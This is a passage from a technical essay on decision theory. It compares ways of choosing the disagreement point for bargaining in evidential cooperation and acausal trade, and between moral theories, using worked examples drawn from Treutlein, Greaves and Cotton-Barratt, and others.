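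This last result is weak support, however, because it holds for too many deals. The same construction works for any deal in which nobody gets less than in the equilibrium, so Ada and Ben could settle on any split from (4, 8) to (8, 4). Treutlein's more general theorem also allows splits outside that range. If Ada believes that Ben would choose Harm unless she did her part, then (3, 9) is also a dependency equilibrium, since the best she could get by refusing is −2. Treutlein points out that the result holds for the threat point too. Dependency equilibria can show that a deal is consistent with evidential reasoning, but they don't help much in choosing a baseline.

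The stand-alone baseline also has the advantage that agents can usually improve on it while giving up little. Someone who is already doing the best for her own goals loses almost nothing by changing course slightly, an observation that Treutlein takes from the economist Robin Hanson. If an agent's options form a quarter circle, it can give up 1% of the most it could produce for itself and produce about 14% of that maximum for the other. The first concession causes a significant loss only where the options have sharp corners, as in Ada's and Ben's table.

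An agent's gains also depend on how many of the others it expects to share its values, because those agents contribute to its fallback. Another of Treutlein's examples has two equally common types, again with quarter-circle options. If an agent thinks the others are equally likely to be either type, Nash's solution gives it 41% more than the baseline. If it thinks three quarters of them share its values, it gains only about 5%, because its fallback is already high when most of the others are doing what it wants. Agents of different types can hold different beliefs about how common each type is, but Treutlein's model requires these beliefs to come from one common prior that everybody knows. He regards this as unrealistic for humans. Agents can use the equilibrium to predict what everyone would do without a deal, but they still need to know how many of each type there are to work out what that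 is worth.

### Agents with no behaviour before trade

Asking what Ben would do if his choice carried no evidence about Ada's is problematic because he may always have reasoned acausally. He may have worked out the idea before he did anything else, and so never had a period of pursuing only his own projects. Most humans have never thought about ECL, so without it they would do roughly what they do now. But if Ben has always reasoned acausally, the question is about a different agent who has his values but not his way of making decisions.

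We also can't simply remove one belief from Ben and see what he does. Treutlein notes that an agent can't settle what its choices imply about others before it decides, because the others are trying to do the same about it. The agent has to make some choices while forming those beliefs. If Ben's beliefs about Ada already depend partly on what he has decided, it isn't obvious what he would decide if we removed the connection.

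The same problem arises in the mathematics of dependency equilibria. If Ada is certain to do her part, the probability that she refuses is zero, so her expected payoff conditional on refusing isn't defined. The definition avoids this by using a sequence of beliefs in which every action has a positive probability, which shrinks towards zero for the actions she won't take. But it puts few limits on what Ben does when Ada refuses. She expects 4 from refusing if he chooses Own and −2 if he chooses Harm. The sequences of beliefs for these two cases have the same limit, although they imply different outcomes if there is no deal.

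One response is to define the baseline without referring to Ben's psychology. If utilities are additively separable, we only need to know which of Ben's actions produces the most for his own values. Ben and Ada can both work this out even if he would never take that action. Agents might converge on this baseline because it is simple. But it is now a stipulation, not a prediction of what happens if Ada refuses, so we need another reason to treat 4 as the least she should accept.

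Even if Ben has an ordinary way of behaving, it may include other deals. If he reasons acausally, turning Ada down gives him no reason to turn down everyone else. Without her, he would then do whatever he had agreed with the others, and those agreements would need baselines of their own. This problem arises only with three or more agents, and it can make the stand-alone baseline unusable.

### Small changes in taste

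Even when both agents have perfectly clear preferences, a small change in one agent's payoff can also greatly change the other's share. Suppose Harm gives Ben 4.01 instead of 3. Ben then slightly prefers Harm to Own, so he ordinarily chooses it, and the stand-alone baseline moves from (4, 4) to (−2, 4.01). The most they can produce together is still 12, so Ada's share is (12 − 2 − 4.01)/2, or just under 3. If Harm gave Ben 3.99, she would get 6.

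A change of 0.02 in Ben's tastes has lowered Ada's payoff by 3. The loss comes from a jump in the baseline. Ada's fallback depends on Ben's favourite action, which can change from one action to a very different one while his own payoff barely moves. The deal itself explains little of the loss, since avoiding Harm lowers Ben's payoff by only 0.01, and Ada could make up for that with a tiny concession. The rule for sharing gains doesn't cause the jump either because, as Treutlein notes, Nash's solution changes continuously with the baseline. Where the agents can't transfer value, Nash's solution limits the damage and Ada gets about 5, but the jump remains.

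This is particularly awkward for agents who can't communicate. If Ada estimates that Harm is worth 3.99 to Ben, and he knows that it is worth 4.01, she expects 6 and he expects 9, even if both have been very careful. If Ada took her uncertainty into account, her expected fallback would fall gradually as Harm became more likely. But Ben knows his own tastes, so his calculation would still jump.

The baseline that leaves Ben out avoids this problem. Without him Ada gets 4 whatever his tastes are, and his own fallback rises only from 4 to 4.01, so she gets 5.995 from the deal. In general, the most an agent can produce for itself changes smoothly with its tastes, but the effect of its favourite action on someone else can change abruptly. However, this baseline failed as a floor when Ben's ordinary behaviour was helpful, and it fails here in the opposite direction, because without a deal Ben will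 choose Harm and Ada will get −2 rather than 4. With two agents, then, the choice is between a baseline that matches what would happen without a deal and one that doesn't overreact to small differences in tastes.

### When two of three can deal without the third

With three or more agents, some can cooperate while ignoring the rest. Treutlein calls a deal coalitionally stable if no group of participants could guarantee all its members more than the deal gives them by acting together. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core. Stability seems important in ECL, because nothing forces an agent to cooperate with everyone if a smaller group offers better terms.

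With the stand-alone baseline, Nash's solution can lead to unstable deals when one agent has little to offer. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 if all pursue their own goals. Players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. They can also help player 3 a lot, but player 3 can barely help them. Nash's solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, so the player who contributes least gains the most, and players 1 and 2 would do better without player 3. The baseline isn't really the cause, since the outcome (5, 5, 3) is stable and gives every player at least 3. A different rule for sharing gains could have picked it.

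His next example is more serious. Each player has three options, and the table lists what each option contributes to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Chosen by player 1 | Chosen by player 2 | Chosen by player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 5 |
| Option 2 | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Option 3 | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |

Option 1 is best for each player's own goals, so the equilibrium payoffs are (5, 5, 15). Player 3 produces 5 of its 15 itself, and the other 10 is a side effect of players 1 and 2 pursuing their separate goals. Players 1 and 2 also share a goal, which they can serve with option 2. If both do so, they get 8 each and player 3 gets only 5.

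Some deals are better for everyone than the equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 both choose option 3, the outcome is (6, 6, 17), which is also the Nash bargaining solution when the equilibrium is the disagreement point. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each without player 3, so they have no reason to settle for 6.

No other deal that respects the baseline is stable either. Suppose player 3 gets at least 15. Players 1 and 2 can then get no more than about 12.67 between them, because moving from option 3 to option 2 lowers player 3's payoff by three units for every unit they gain. To keep players 1 and 2 from leaving together, at least one of them must get 8. The other must get at least 5, which it can secure alone. They therefore need at least 13 between them, which is more than they can get. Treutlein concludes that in some games no stable outcome gives everyone at least the equilibrium payoff,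 and he considers this a strong argument against using the equilibrium as a baseline.

Its strength depends on whether players 1 and 2 can leave together without any contact. In this example they probably could, since their positions are symmetric and each can infer that the other is tempted in the same way. In a large world with many possible groups, it would be much harder to know which one to join. Treutlein describes this as a difficult coalition-finding problem that would make ECL even more complicated to implement.

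Players 1 and 2 might also have an evidential reason to stay. If they leave out player 3 because it has nothing to offer them, that may be evidence that other agents will leave them out when their positions are reversed. If we can compare the players' units, (6, 6, 17) adds up to 29 and (8, 8, 5) to 21, so an agent equally likely to be in any of the three positions would prefer that nobody formed the smaller group. But as with Armstrong's appeal to ignorance, an agent who expects to usually be wanted as a partner has less reason to care about those who aren't.

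### A baseline that allows for coalitions

Treutlein proposes a replacement for the equilibrium baseline that takes such coalitions into account. Player *j*'s fallback is

*d*ⱼ = *m*ⱼ + the sum of *A*ᵢⱼ over every other player *i*.

Here *m*ⱼ is the most that player *j* can produce for itself. *A*ᵢⱼ is the least that player *i* might contribute to player *j* as a member of some group, possibly just *i* itself, whose members had reached a Pareto-optimal compromise. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every other player makes whichever deal is worst for *j*. But it excludes threats, because a Pareto-optimal compromise would never include hurting *j* for no other benefit.

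For two agents, this gives the stand-alone baseline again. No compromise between Ada and Ben would include an action of Ben's that is worse for Ada than his favourite, because it would be no better for him. The least he might contribute is therefore what his favourite action gives her. The new baseline is (4, 4), and it excludes Harm as long as Harm is worth less to Ben than Own. Once Harm is worth 4.01 to him, it becomes his favourite and Ada's fallback drops to −2 as before, so the proposal doesn't solve the problem of small changes in taste.

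With three players it does change the baseline. In the example above, players 1 and 2 might cooperate with each other by choosing option 2, which contributes nothing to player 3, so player 3's fallback is 5 instead of 15. Player 1 can produce 5 for itself, but player 2 might choose option 1, which gives player 1 nothing, so player 1's fallback is 5. The same goes for player 2, so the new baseline is (5, 5, 5).

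Treutlein says this baseline guarantees stability, but it doesn't in his own example. Suppose that players 1 and 2 choose option 2 with probability *b* and otherwise choose option 3, and player 3 chooses option 1. Players 1 and 2 each get 6 + 2*b*, and player 3 gets 17 − 12*b*. The product of the gains over (5, 5, 5) is (1 + 2*b*)²(12 − 12*b*), which is largest at *b* = ½. Nash's solution is therefore (7, 7, 11). Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each without player 3, so they would leave.

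In the earlier example, where player 3 has little to offer, the replacement baseline is (3, 3, 3), the same as the equilibrium. So Nash's solution doesn't change and is no more stable than before.

The new baseline is what each player can secure alone, given the deals that others might make without that player. This lowers player 3's fallback but leaves out what players 1 and 2 can achieve as a pair. Treutlein is right that if the baseline is in the core, Nash's solution is too. The solution gives everyone at least as much as the baseline, so any group that could improve on the solution could also improve on the baseline. He also proves that, with additively separable utilities, the core always contains at least one outcome, provided that the players outside a group may make the deals that are worst for it. But (5, 5, 5) isn't in the core, since players 1 and 2 can improve on it together.

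A baseline in the core would solve the stability problem but leave nothing to bargain over. The group of all players counts as a group too, so an outcome is in the core only if no other outcome would make everyone better off. In the example, choosing (8, 8, 5), which is in the core, would already decide the division, because players 1 and 2 are getting the most they can from each other and can't give player 3 more without accepting less themselves.

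## Worst-case outcomes as the baseline

Treutlein's replacement for the equilibrium baseline is pessimistic, but it assumes that the other agents do what is good for themselves. Without that assumption, an agent's fallback depends on the worst the others could do to it, whether or not they would want to. Ben's option to choose Harm then lowers Ada's fallback, even though he would rather choose Own.

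### Two kinds of worst case

An agent's worst-case payoff is the lowest it gets in any outcome the agents can bring about. Ada's is −3, which she gets if she shares and Ben chooses Harm. Ben's is 3, which he gets if Ada chooses Own and he chooses Share or Harm. The two payoffs can come from different outcomes, so the pair need not be feasible. Here it isn't, because Ben gets 6 in the only outcome where Ada gets −3. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) call the pair of worst-case payoffs the anti-utopia point. Their paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, studies how someone unsure which moral theory is right could decide by imagining the theories bargaining.

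The security levels are higher. By choosing Own, Ada can guarantee herself −2 and Ben can guarantee himself 4. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) uses the pair of security levels as the disagreement point for two players who play the same game repeatedly. The levels come from solving two zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the first, Ben would try only to minimize Ada's payoff, and in the second, Ada would try only to minimize Ben's.

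With additively separable utilities, an agent's security level is the most it can produce for itself plus the least the other might contribute, which is 4 − 6 for Ada and 4 + 0 for Ben. Its worst feasible outcome is the least it might produce for itself plus that same contribution from the other, which is 3 − 6 for Ada and 3 + 0 for Ben.

In the example, that difference is 1 for both agents. Ada's fallback is 6 below Ben's under either baseline, so if the agents can transfer value one for one, (−3, 3) leads to the same split as the security levels, 3 for her and 9 for him. Without transfers, Nash's solution is (6, 6) from (−3, 3) and (5, 6.33) from the security levels.

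Suppose Ada could also burn down everything in her region, which would give her −20 and Ben 0. Her worst feasible outcome would fall to −26, and the split formula would give her (12 − 26 − 3)/2 = −8.5. She would reject this, because Own guarantees her −2. Her security level doesn't change, because she would never start the fire. The security level is therefore the better baseline of the two, since using the worst feasible outcome can leave an agent with less than it can guarantee itself.

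### What these baselines don't need to know

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered worst cases because they faced a problem much like that of acausal traders. Moral theories in someone's head don't really negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. To compute a worst case, we only need to know which actions are possible and what each is worth to the two agents, so two strangers with the same information will compute the same point. They don't need to know whether Ben has always reasoned acausally, or what he would do if he stopped believing that Ada's choice is linked to his.

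The security level also avoids the jump that a small change in Ben's tastes can cause in the stand-alone baseline. If Harm is worth 3.99 to him, the security levels are (−2, 4), and if it is worth 4.01, they are (−2, 4.01). Ada's share is about 3 in both cases, so she avoids a sudden loss, but only because she gets the lower share all along. Still, if she and Ben have slightly different estimates of his tastes, they will expect nearly the same split.

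The worst-case baseline also gives a single answer where the stand-alone baseline gives several. In the earlier example, where Ada and Ben both want a book to survive, each can guarantee 4 by copying it but only 3 by working on the private project, so the worst-case baseline is (4, 4).

In simple cases, worst-case baselines can give sensible results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if there are two theories and two options, and each theory's fallback is its less favoured option, Nash's solution matches a lottery that gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. Someone with 60% credence in a theory that favours one charity, and 40% in a theory that favours another, could divide the money 60–40.

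Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, want the same 60–40 split but use a different baseline. They imagine that each theory owns a share of the money and, without a deal, spends it as it likes. Adding a harmful charity that neither theory supports would not change this stand-alone baseline, but it might change a worst-case one. Kaczmarek and colleagues have to invent the ownership shares, whereas Ada and Ben each control a region. Acausal traders therefore have less need of a worst-case baseline than moral theories do, even if it is hard to say what each trader would do with its region.

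### A floor that leaves most deals open

The other main argument for the security level is that, as Munoz de Cote and Littman put it, no rational player will agree to less. That much is right. Ada expects at least −2 from Own, whatever she believes Ben would do if she refused a deal, so she should refuse any deal worth less to her.

But this argument supports only a minimum payoff for each agent. If Ada must get at least −2 and Ben at least 4, any split of the 12 from (−2, 14) to (8, 4) is acceptable, including both (6, 6) and (3, 9). It doesn't follow that gains should be measured from those minimums, so that Ada gains 5 when she gets 3. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton made the same distinction about outside options, and a rule for dividing gains can use the maximin payoff as a minimum without measuring gains from it.

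The worst-case baseline is also about as low as a disagreement point can be. Treutlein finds that the set of deals that are stable against groups leaving is largest when each group expects the worst possible response from everyone outside it, because such groups have the least reason to leave. Similarly, an agent who assumes that refusal will bring the worst response has to accept almost any deal.

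Suppose that if Ada refuses and chooses Own, Ben chooses Harm with probability *h* and Own otherwise. Her expected payoff from refusing is then 4 − 6*h*, so accepting 3 is better only if *h* is above one sixth. Harm lowers Ben's own payoff by 1, so he has no reason to choose it unless he wants to punish her or influence the terms. Using −2 as the baseline amounts to assuming that *h* is 1.

That assumption has a justification in the games that Munoz de Cote and Littman study, where the players meet repeatedly and a player who breaks the agreement can expect the other to attack in later rounds. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, implies that such punishments can support any feasible payoffs above the security levels. This leaves infinitely many deals, so Munoz de Cote and Littman need a further rule to choose one. They pick the deal that maximizes the smaller of the two players'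 gains over the security levels, and they acknowledge that other choices, such as Nash's solution, are also justifiable. Ada and Ben, however, have no later rounds in which either could attack.

### Options that nobody would choose

A worst-case baseline can change when an agent gains an option that no one would ever use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a form of utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications, and the table gives their value on each view.

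| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The last application, for the rat experiment, is hopeless on both views, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it very plausible that Abdullah should decide exactly as if he had never received it. But he won't if he gives the two views equal weight and uses their worst outcomes as the baseline. Without the rat experiment, the worst outcomes are 10 on the view on which all species count and 0 on the other. Nash's solution is to fund the disease project, which has gains of 5 and 9 and a product of 45, while cash has a product of 0. With the rat experiment, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0. Cash now has a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project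 65 × 9 = 585, so Abdullah funds cash instead. No mixture of applications does better in either case. Adding an experiment that he would never fund therefore makes the outcome 5 worse on the view on which all species count, even though the experiment is terrible on that view.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using each side's worst outcome among those on the Pareto frontier. The rat experiment then has no effect, and neither does Harm, since every outcome that includes Harm is worse for both Ada and Ben than some other outcome. Without transfers, each of them gets between 3 and 7 on the frontier, so the baseline is (3, 3) and Nash's solution is (6, 6).

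This baseline is still a poor description of what happens without a deal. Ada's worst outcome on the frontier is the one Ben would choose if he controlled both regions, in which she shares and he doesn't. An agent who could make huge sacrifices for the other would have a very low fallback under this rule, though it would never make those sacrifices without a deal. If the agents can transfer value one for one without limit, the frontier has no worst outcome for either agent.

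Another possible repair is to count only harmful acts that the other agent would benefit from. In *Super-Nash Performance*, Ismail (2019) proposes a similar test for agreements, in which an agreement's value to a player is the lowest payoff the player would get if the others either kept to it or switched to something better for themselves. If we start from Own against Own, Ben can't gain by switching, so Ada's value is 4 and Harm doesn't affect it.

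But this test has to start from some agreement, and the answer depends on which one. If we start from both sharing, Ben can gain by switching to Own, which gives him 7 instead of 6 and leaves Ada with 3. Because Harm is worth as much to him as Share, he would also gain slightly from a lottery that almost always picks Harm and occasionally picks Own. If we allow such lotteries, Ada's worst case falls almost to −3. Starting from Own against Own avoids this, but it means we have already chosen the stand-alone baseline. It also brings back the jump, since Harm becomes a better choice for Ben once it is worth 4.01 to him.

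### Very bad worst cases

Some agents have no worst case. If Ada's utility falls by the same amount with every additional creature that suffers, and there is no limit to how many Ben could create, then for any outcome there is a worse one. Her security level is undefined, and so is every gain measured from it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this problem by assuming that utilities over the available options are bounded. Finite resources would provide a bound, but to find it Ada would have to know how bad a distant civilisation could make things for her if it devoted all its resources to doing so. Nobody has much reason to work out how it would do this, so two strangers may well come up with different plans. The baseline does require only a list of actions, but the list could be very hard to write.

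Even a finite worst case can distort the division. A reader gave an example in a comment on John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), a forum post about whose values advanced AI should serve. One worldview cares about suffering everywhere, in proportion to its amount, while the other cares mostly about local matters and is indifferent to immense suffering elsewhere. The table shows what two options are worth to each worldview, measured first from the status quo and then from the worst possible outcome.

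| | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 2, 10 | 20 | 10,002, 12 | 120,024 |
| Second option | 4, 6 | 24 | 10,004, 8 | 80,032 |

Nash's solution favours the second option when gains are measured from the status quo, and the first when they are measured from the worst case. It maximises the product of the gains, so only proportional changes matter. Moving from the first option to the second doubles the first worldview's gain over the status quo. The same move raises its gain over its worst case by only about 0.02%, while the second worldview loses a third of its own gain. As the first worldview's worst case gets deeper, Nash's solution comes closer to picking whatever is best for the second worldview.

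A less extreme baseline can also change the result. If we start from the status quo and lower only the first worldview's baseline, by just over 1 unit, the first option wins. The same problem arises if we replace Nash's solution with the rule that Munoz de Cote and Littman use, which makes the smaller gain as large as possible. That rule also selects the second option when the baseline is the status quo and the first when it is the worst case.

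The same thing would happen to Ada if Harm lowered her payoff by 10 instead of 6. Her security level would be −6, and even without transfers, Nash's solution would be (3, 7), where she shares and Ben gives her nothing in return.

The commenter had tried dividing a budget by Nash bargaining between moral views, and found that the results depended heavily on the default. When the default was that each view spent its own share, good compromises were hard to find, because each view usually preferred its own projects. A neutral zero as the default produced compromises, but many of the views would rather have had their share of the money. A lower baseline can thus make more deals look acceptable even when many parties would rather keep their own resources.

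### Agents with little to lose

Worst-case baselines favour agents who can't lose much. In the example of the two worldviews, the locally focused one does better from the worst case because it gives no weight to distant suffering. In Abdullah's case, the view that gives weight to rats does worse because of that weight. The baseline would be especially awkward for ECL, which relies on agents caring about what happens in other regions. Suppose two agents value distant happiness equally, but only one also minds distant suffering. The one that minds suffering will have the lower fallback and get worse terms, although it has more reason to want a deal.

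An agent with a terrible worst case could reasonably be expected to concede more if the agreement prevented that outcome, as a peace treaty might, because that agent would benefit most. But the deal doesn't save Ada from Harm, since Ben would choose Own even if no one had ever thought of a deal.

Ada's vulnerability lowers her share only because Ben is not equally vulnerable. If she could also choose Harm, with the same effects on Ben as his choosing it has on her, the security levels would be (−2, −2) and they would get 6 each.

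## A default averaged over a prior

The worst-case baseline treats Harm as certain, and the stand-alone baseline ignores it unless it is Ben's favourite action. Another option is to give Harm a probability. Each agent's fallback is then its expected payoff, averaged over what agents of the relevant kinds might do without a deal. The probabilities come from a prior, which is what an agent believes before it has any particular evidence about the other.

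Suppose that without a deal Ada chooses Own, while Ben chooses Harm with probability *q* and Own otherwise. Ada then expects 4 − 6*q* and Ben expects 4 − *q*. If they can split the 12 in any way, Ada gets

(12 + (4 − 6*q*) − (4 − *q*))/2 = 6 − 2.5*q*.

This is the stand-alone baseline at *q* = 0, which gives her 6, and the threat point at *q* = 1, which gives her 3.5. At *q* = 0.2 she gets 5.5 and Ben gets 6.5. Each gains 2 + 3.5*q* over the averaged fallback, so both prefer the deal whatever *q* is.

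Averaging also smooths out the jump that a small change in Ben's tastes can cause, but only if both agents use the same probability that he prefers Harm. If he does prefer Harm and the shared probability is 0.2, he has to ignore what he knows and accept about 6.6 instead of the 9 his own calculation would give him.

### Where the probabilities could come from

One source is a common prior, a distribution that all the agents know and start from. Treutlein's equilibrium baseline is already an average of this kind, though it averages over who the other agents are and takes what each type would do as given. With no deal, an agent of type *t* expects

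what it produces for itself + (*n* − 1) × the sum over types *t*′ of *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × what an agent of type *t*′ contributes to it.

Here *n* is the number of agents, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to any other agent having type *t*′. The disagreement point lists these expected payoffs, one for each type.

Suppose there are three agents, each equally likely to be either of two types, and each can produce at most 1 for its own type. An agent knows its own type, so it expects two agents of that type, counting itself, and one of the other. Agents of different types therefore expect different populations. But they all know the prior, so each can work out what both types expect and reach the same baseline, (2, 2). We could cover Ada's doubts about Harm by treating the Bens who would choose Harm as a separate type.

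Another source is the record of failed bargains. If one side damaged the other at its own expense in one of every five strikes or broken negotiations, Ada might set *q* at 0.2. But those parties were in contact, and some of them did damage to influence the next round of talks. Ada and Ben have no next round. The sample is also skewed toward hostile parties, whose talks probably fail more often than those between friendly ones.

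A third method takes the probabilities from an imaginary lottery that picks one agent, the random dictator, to decide everything in both regions. If any split from (12, 0) to (0, 12) is possible, whoever wins takes all 12, and with even odds the average is (6, 6). This point is already on the Pareto frontier, so there is nothing left to bargain over. If Ada and Ben can't transfer value, she would choose (7, 3) and he would choose (3, 7). The average is then (5, 5), from which all three rules for sharing gains lead to (6, 6). Harm affects neither average, because neither dictator would pick it.

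The random dictator is less neutral than it looks, because its result depends on how much the dictator can impose on the other agent. If the dictator can push the other agent down to its security level but no further, Ben would choose (−2, 14) and Ada would choose (8, 4). These average to (3, 9), the same split that the worst-case baseline gives. The jump can also return. If Harm is worth 4.01 to Ben and the agents can't transfer value, Ben as dictator would have Ada share and would choose Harm himself, for payoffs of (−3, 7.01). Ada's average fallback then drops from 5 to 2.

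An equal lottery also gives every agent the same chance of winning, regardless of what they control. Armstrong's slug, which has one leaf, would have an even chance of running the republic's galaxy, and the republic would do better by refusing. Weighting the lottery by resources would help, but without acausal deals nobody can decide what happens in a region they can't reach. If Ada and Ben are each dictator only over their own region, the result is the stand-alone baseline again.

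### Bargaining between moral theories

The random dictator makes more sense for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, because there is only one decision to make and any of the theories could in principle determine it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt define the dictator point for this case by weighting the lottery by the person's credences in the theories. They also consider the two worst-case points and a baseline that doesn't depend on the theories' rankings, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

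They don't think any of these is uniquely compelling, and see the task as just finding a disagreement point that makes the whole theory give satisfactory answers. This is reasonable for one person, who can compare the answers and pick. It works less well for Ada and Ben, because each would have to judge separately which answers are satisfactory, and they have opposite interests in the result.

The choice of disagreement point can override a person's credences. Suppose someone is 99% confident in one theory and 1% confident in another. The first option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, and the second option is worth the reverse. If disagreement is worth 0 to both theories, Nash's solution, weighted by credence, gives the second option a probability of 1%. If disagreement is instead worth −100 to the first theory, the solution picks the second option with certainty, because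 almost any deal is far better for the first theory than disagreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify this pattern as the condition under which bargaining becomes fanatical, meaning that a theory the person barely believes determines what they do.

They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the standard approach, which chooses the option with the highest expected value across theories. Their two main objections apply to acausal trade to different degrees.

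The first problem is that Nash's solution treats dividing a charitable budget between two causes as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which one gets all of it. People who want to split their giving usually don't think the coin is just as good. This is less of a problem in ECL, because with a very large number of similar agents the coin tosses would average out, and the total would be divided in roughly the intended proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a similar defence for a population of donors, but they think a theory of moral uncertainty should come before such questions of coordination.

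The second objection is more serious for agents who can't communicate. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a fixed sum to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence between utilitarianism, which gives the donation decision much more weight, and a commonsense view, which gives the killing decision much more weight. If the two views bargain over each decision separately, a fair coin settles each one, and on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers the expected value is 0 for both views. If they bargain over both decisions together, Jenny lets two die and donates to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each view. Two acausal traders would therefore need to share a view of which decisions belong to one deal, as well as a baseline.

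### When the priors differ

The advantages of the averaged baseline all depend on both agents averaging with the same probabilities. Suppose Ada thinks that Ben would choose Harm with probability 0.2, and Ben thinks the probability is 0.6. She aims at (5.5, 6.5) and he aims at (4.5, 7.5). Ada wants 5.5 for herself and Ben wants 7.5 for himself, so their claims add up to 13 when only 12 is available. In general, the two claims exceed the available total by 2.5 times Ben's probability minus Ada's.

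If each agent does its part only when it predicts that the other is aiming at the same outcome, there is no deal. If instead each carries out half of the outcome it is aiming at, Ada's region produces (2.75, 3.25) and Ben's produces (2.25, 3.75). The total is (5, 7), the same as if both had used a probability of 0.4. Each gets half a unit less than planned, but they waste nothing, because they can still transfer value one for one.

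Where the trade-offs are smooth, disagreement about the baseline wastes some of the gains from trade. Treutlein says it is unclear how much agents would lose by using different models or bargaining solutions, but his example in which each agent's options form a quarter circle allows a rough estimate. Suppose each agent can produce at most 1 unit of utility for itself. With no deal each gets 1, and with an ideal compromise each gets about 1.41. If each counts the other's utility at 70% of its own when choosing its action, both get about 1.39 and lose roughly 5% of the gains from trade. If each counts it at 50%, they lose about 18%. Modest disagreement about the baseline therefore mostly affects how the gains are divided and wastes little of them.

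On some frontiers, the value of *q* doesn't affect the solution. If Ada and Ben can't transfer value, Nash's solution is (6, 6) for every *q* from 0 to 1, so they could disagree completely about Ben and still choose matching actions.

Still, there are good reasons to expect large differences. Agents in distant regions have seen different histories, and neither can check the other's evidence. The average is also very sensitive to rare disasters. If Ada gives a probability of 1% to an act that would lower her payoff by 600, her expected fallback falls from 4 to −2, the same as if Ben were certain to choose Harm. At 0.1%, it would fall only to 3.4, and strangers are unlikely to agree on which probability is right.

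Treutlein leaves differing priors to future work. He says that relaxing the common prior might shrink the gains from trade further or break the analysis completely. One suggestion he makes is to replace common knowledge with common *p*-belief. Under this weaker condition, everyone assigns a claim probability at least *p*, everyone assigns probability at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. This would allow agents some doubt about whether others share their prior, but it wouldn't settle what Ada and Ben should do once they realise their priors differ.

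### Averaging the baselines or the deals

Even agents with the same prior have to decide what to average. They could average the possible baselines and work out one deal from the result, or work out a deal for each possible baseline and average the deals.

If value transfers one for one between the agents, the two methods agree. The split formula only adds, subtracts and halves the fallbacks, so we can average before or after applying it. In the running example, Ada gets 6 if the split uses the stand-alone baseline and 3.5 if it uses the threat point. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 5.5, as before.

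Averaging the deals and averaging the baselines can give different results where the frontier bends. One of Treutlein's games has an equilibrium at (3, 3) and a threat point at (−3, 2). Part of its Pareto frontier is the straight edge from (4, 4) to (2, 5), and beyond (4, 4) the frontier drops steeply towards (5, 2). Nash's solution is (4, 4) from the equilibrium and (2.5, 4.75) from the threat point. If the two baselines are equally likely, the average of these deals is (3.25, 4.375), but the average of the baselines is (0, 2.5), which leads to (3.5, 4.25). The first player does better if they average the baselines, and the second does better if they average the deals.

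The corner at (4, 4) causes the difference. If the edge had continued straight past it, Nash's solution from (3, 3) would have been (4.5, 3.75), and the average of the two deals would also have been (3.5, 4.25). When every possible baseline leads to a point inside the same straight edge, Nash's solution gives the same result whether we average the baselines or the deals. The equal-gains rule has this property too. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution generally lacks it, because it also depends on each agent's best possible gain, which may be reached on another part of the frontier.

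Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list Chun and Thomson's *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (1990) among the works that justify Nash's solution by axioms.

Averaging the deals is also wasteful when the frontier is smoothly curved. With the quarter-circle options, suppose one baseline leads to a deal of about (1.64, 1.15) and its mirror image leads to (1.15, 1.64). The average of the two deals is (1.39, 1.39), while the average of the two baselines is symmetric and leads to (1.41, 1.41). The averaged deal can never be better for both agents than the deal from the averaged baseline, because the latter is already on the frontier.

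This favours averaging the baselines when Ada and Ben are unsure what would happen without a deal. They will never find out, so they have no reason to plan separately for each possibility. Averaging doesn't help if Ada is unsure which baseline Ben is using. If half of all Bens use the equilibrium and half use the threat point, the two groups will carry out their parts of different deals, and Ada will face a mixture of the two whatever she does.

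### Fallbacks that only one agent knows

An agent often knows its own fallback better than anyone else does. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies two bargainers who each know what every possible agreement is worth to both of them, but not what disagreement is worth to the other. Both know that some agreement is better for both than disagreement. The question is whether a bargainer with a better fallback can get a better deal, as it would under all the standard solutions if the fallbacks were known.

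In one example, two people must agree on which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they can't agree. A more risk-averse person minds disagreement less, because a certain 25 cents is worth more to them relative to a gamble on the dollar. If both people's attitudes to risk were known, the standard solutions would give the more risk-averse one a better chance of getting the dollar. But if these attitudes are private, and both people are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, the toss is the only symmetric arrangement that always ends in agreement.

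The reason is easiest to see when the two bargainers' fallbacks are statistically independent. Suppose Own might be worth either 4 or 5 to Ada, and only she knows which. If Ben's fallback is 4, the split formula gives her 6 in the first case and 6.5 in the second. But if a rule gave her more for claiming 5, she would claim 5 in both cases. So the rule must give her the same either way, unless it discourages false claims by sometimes letting the deal fail.

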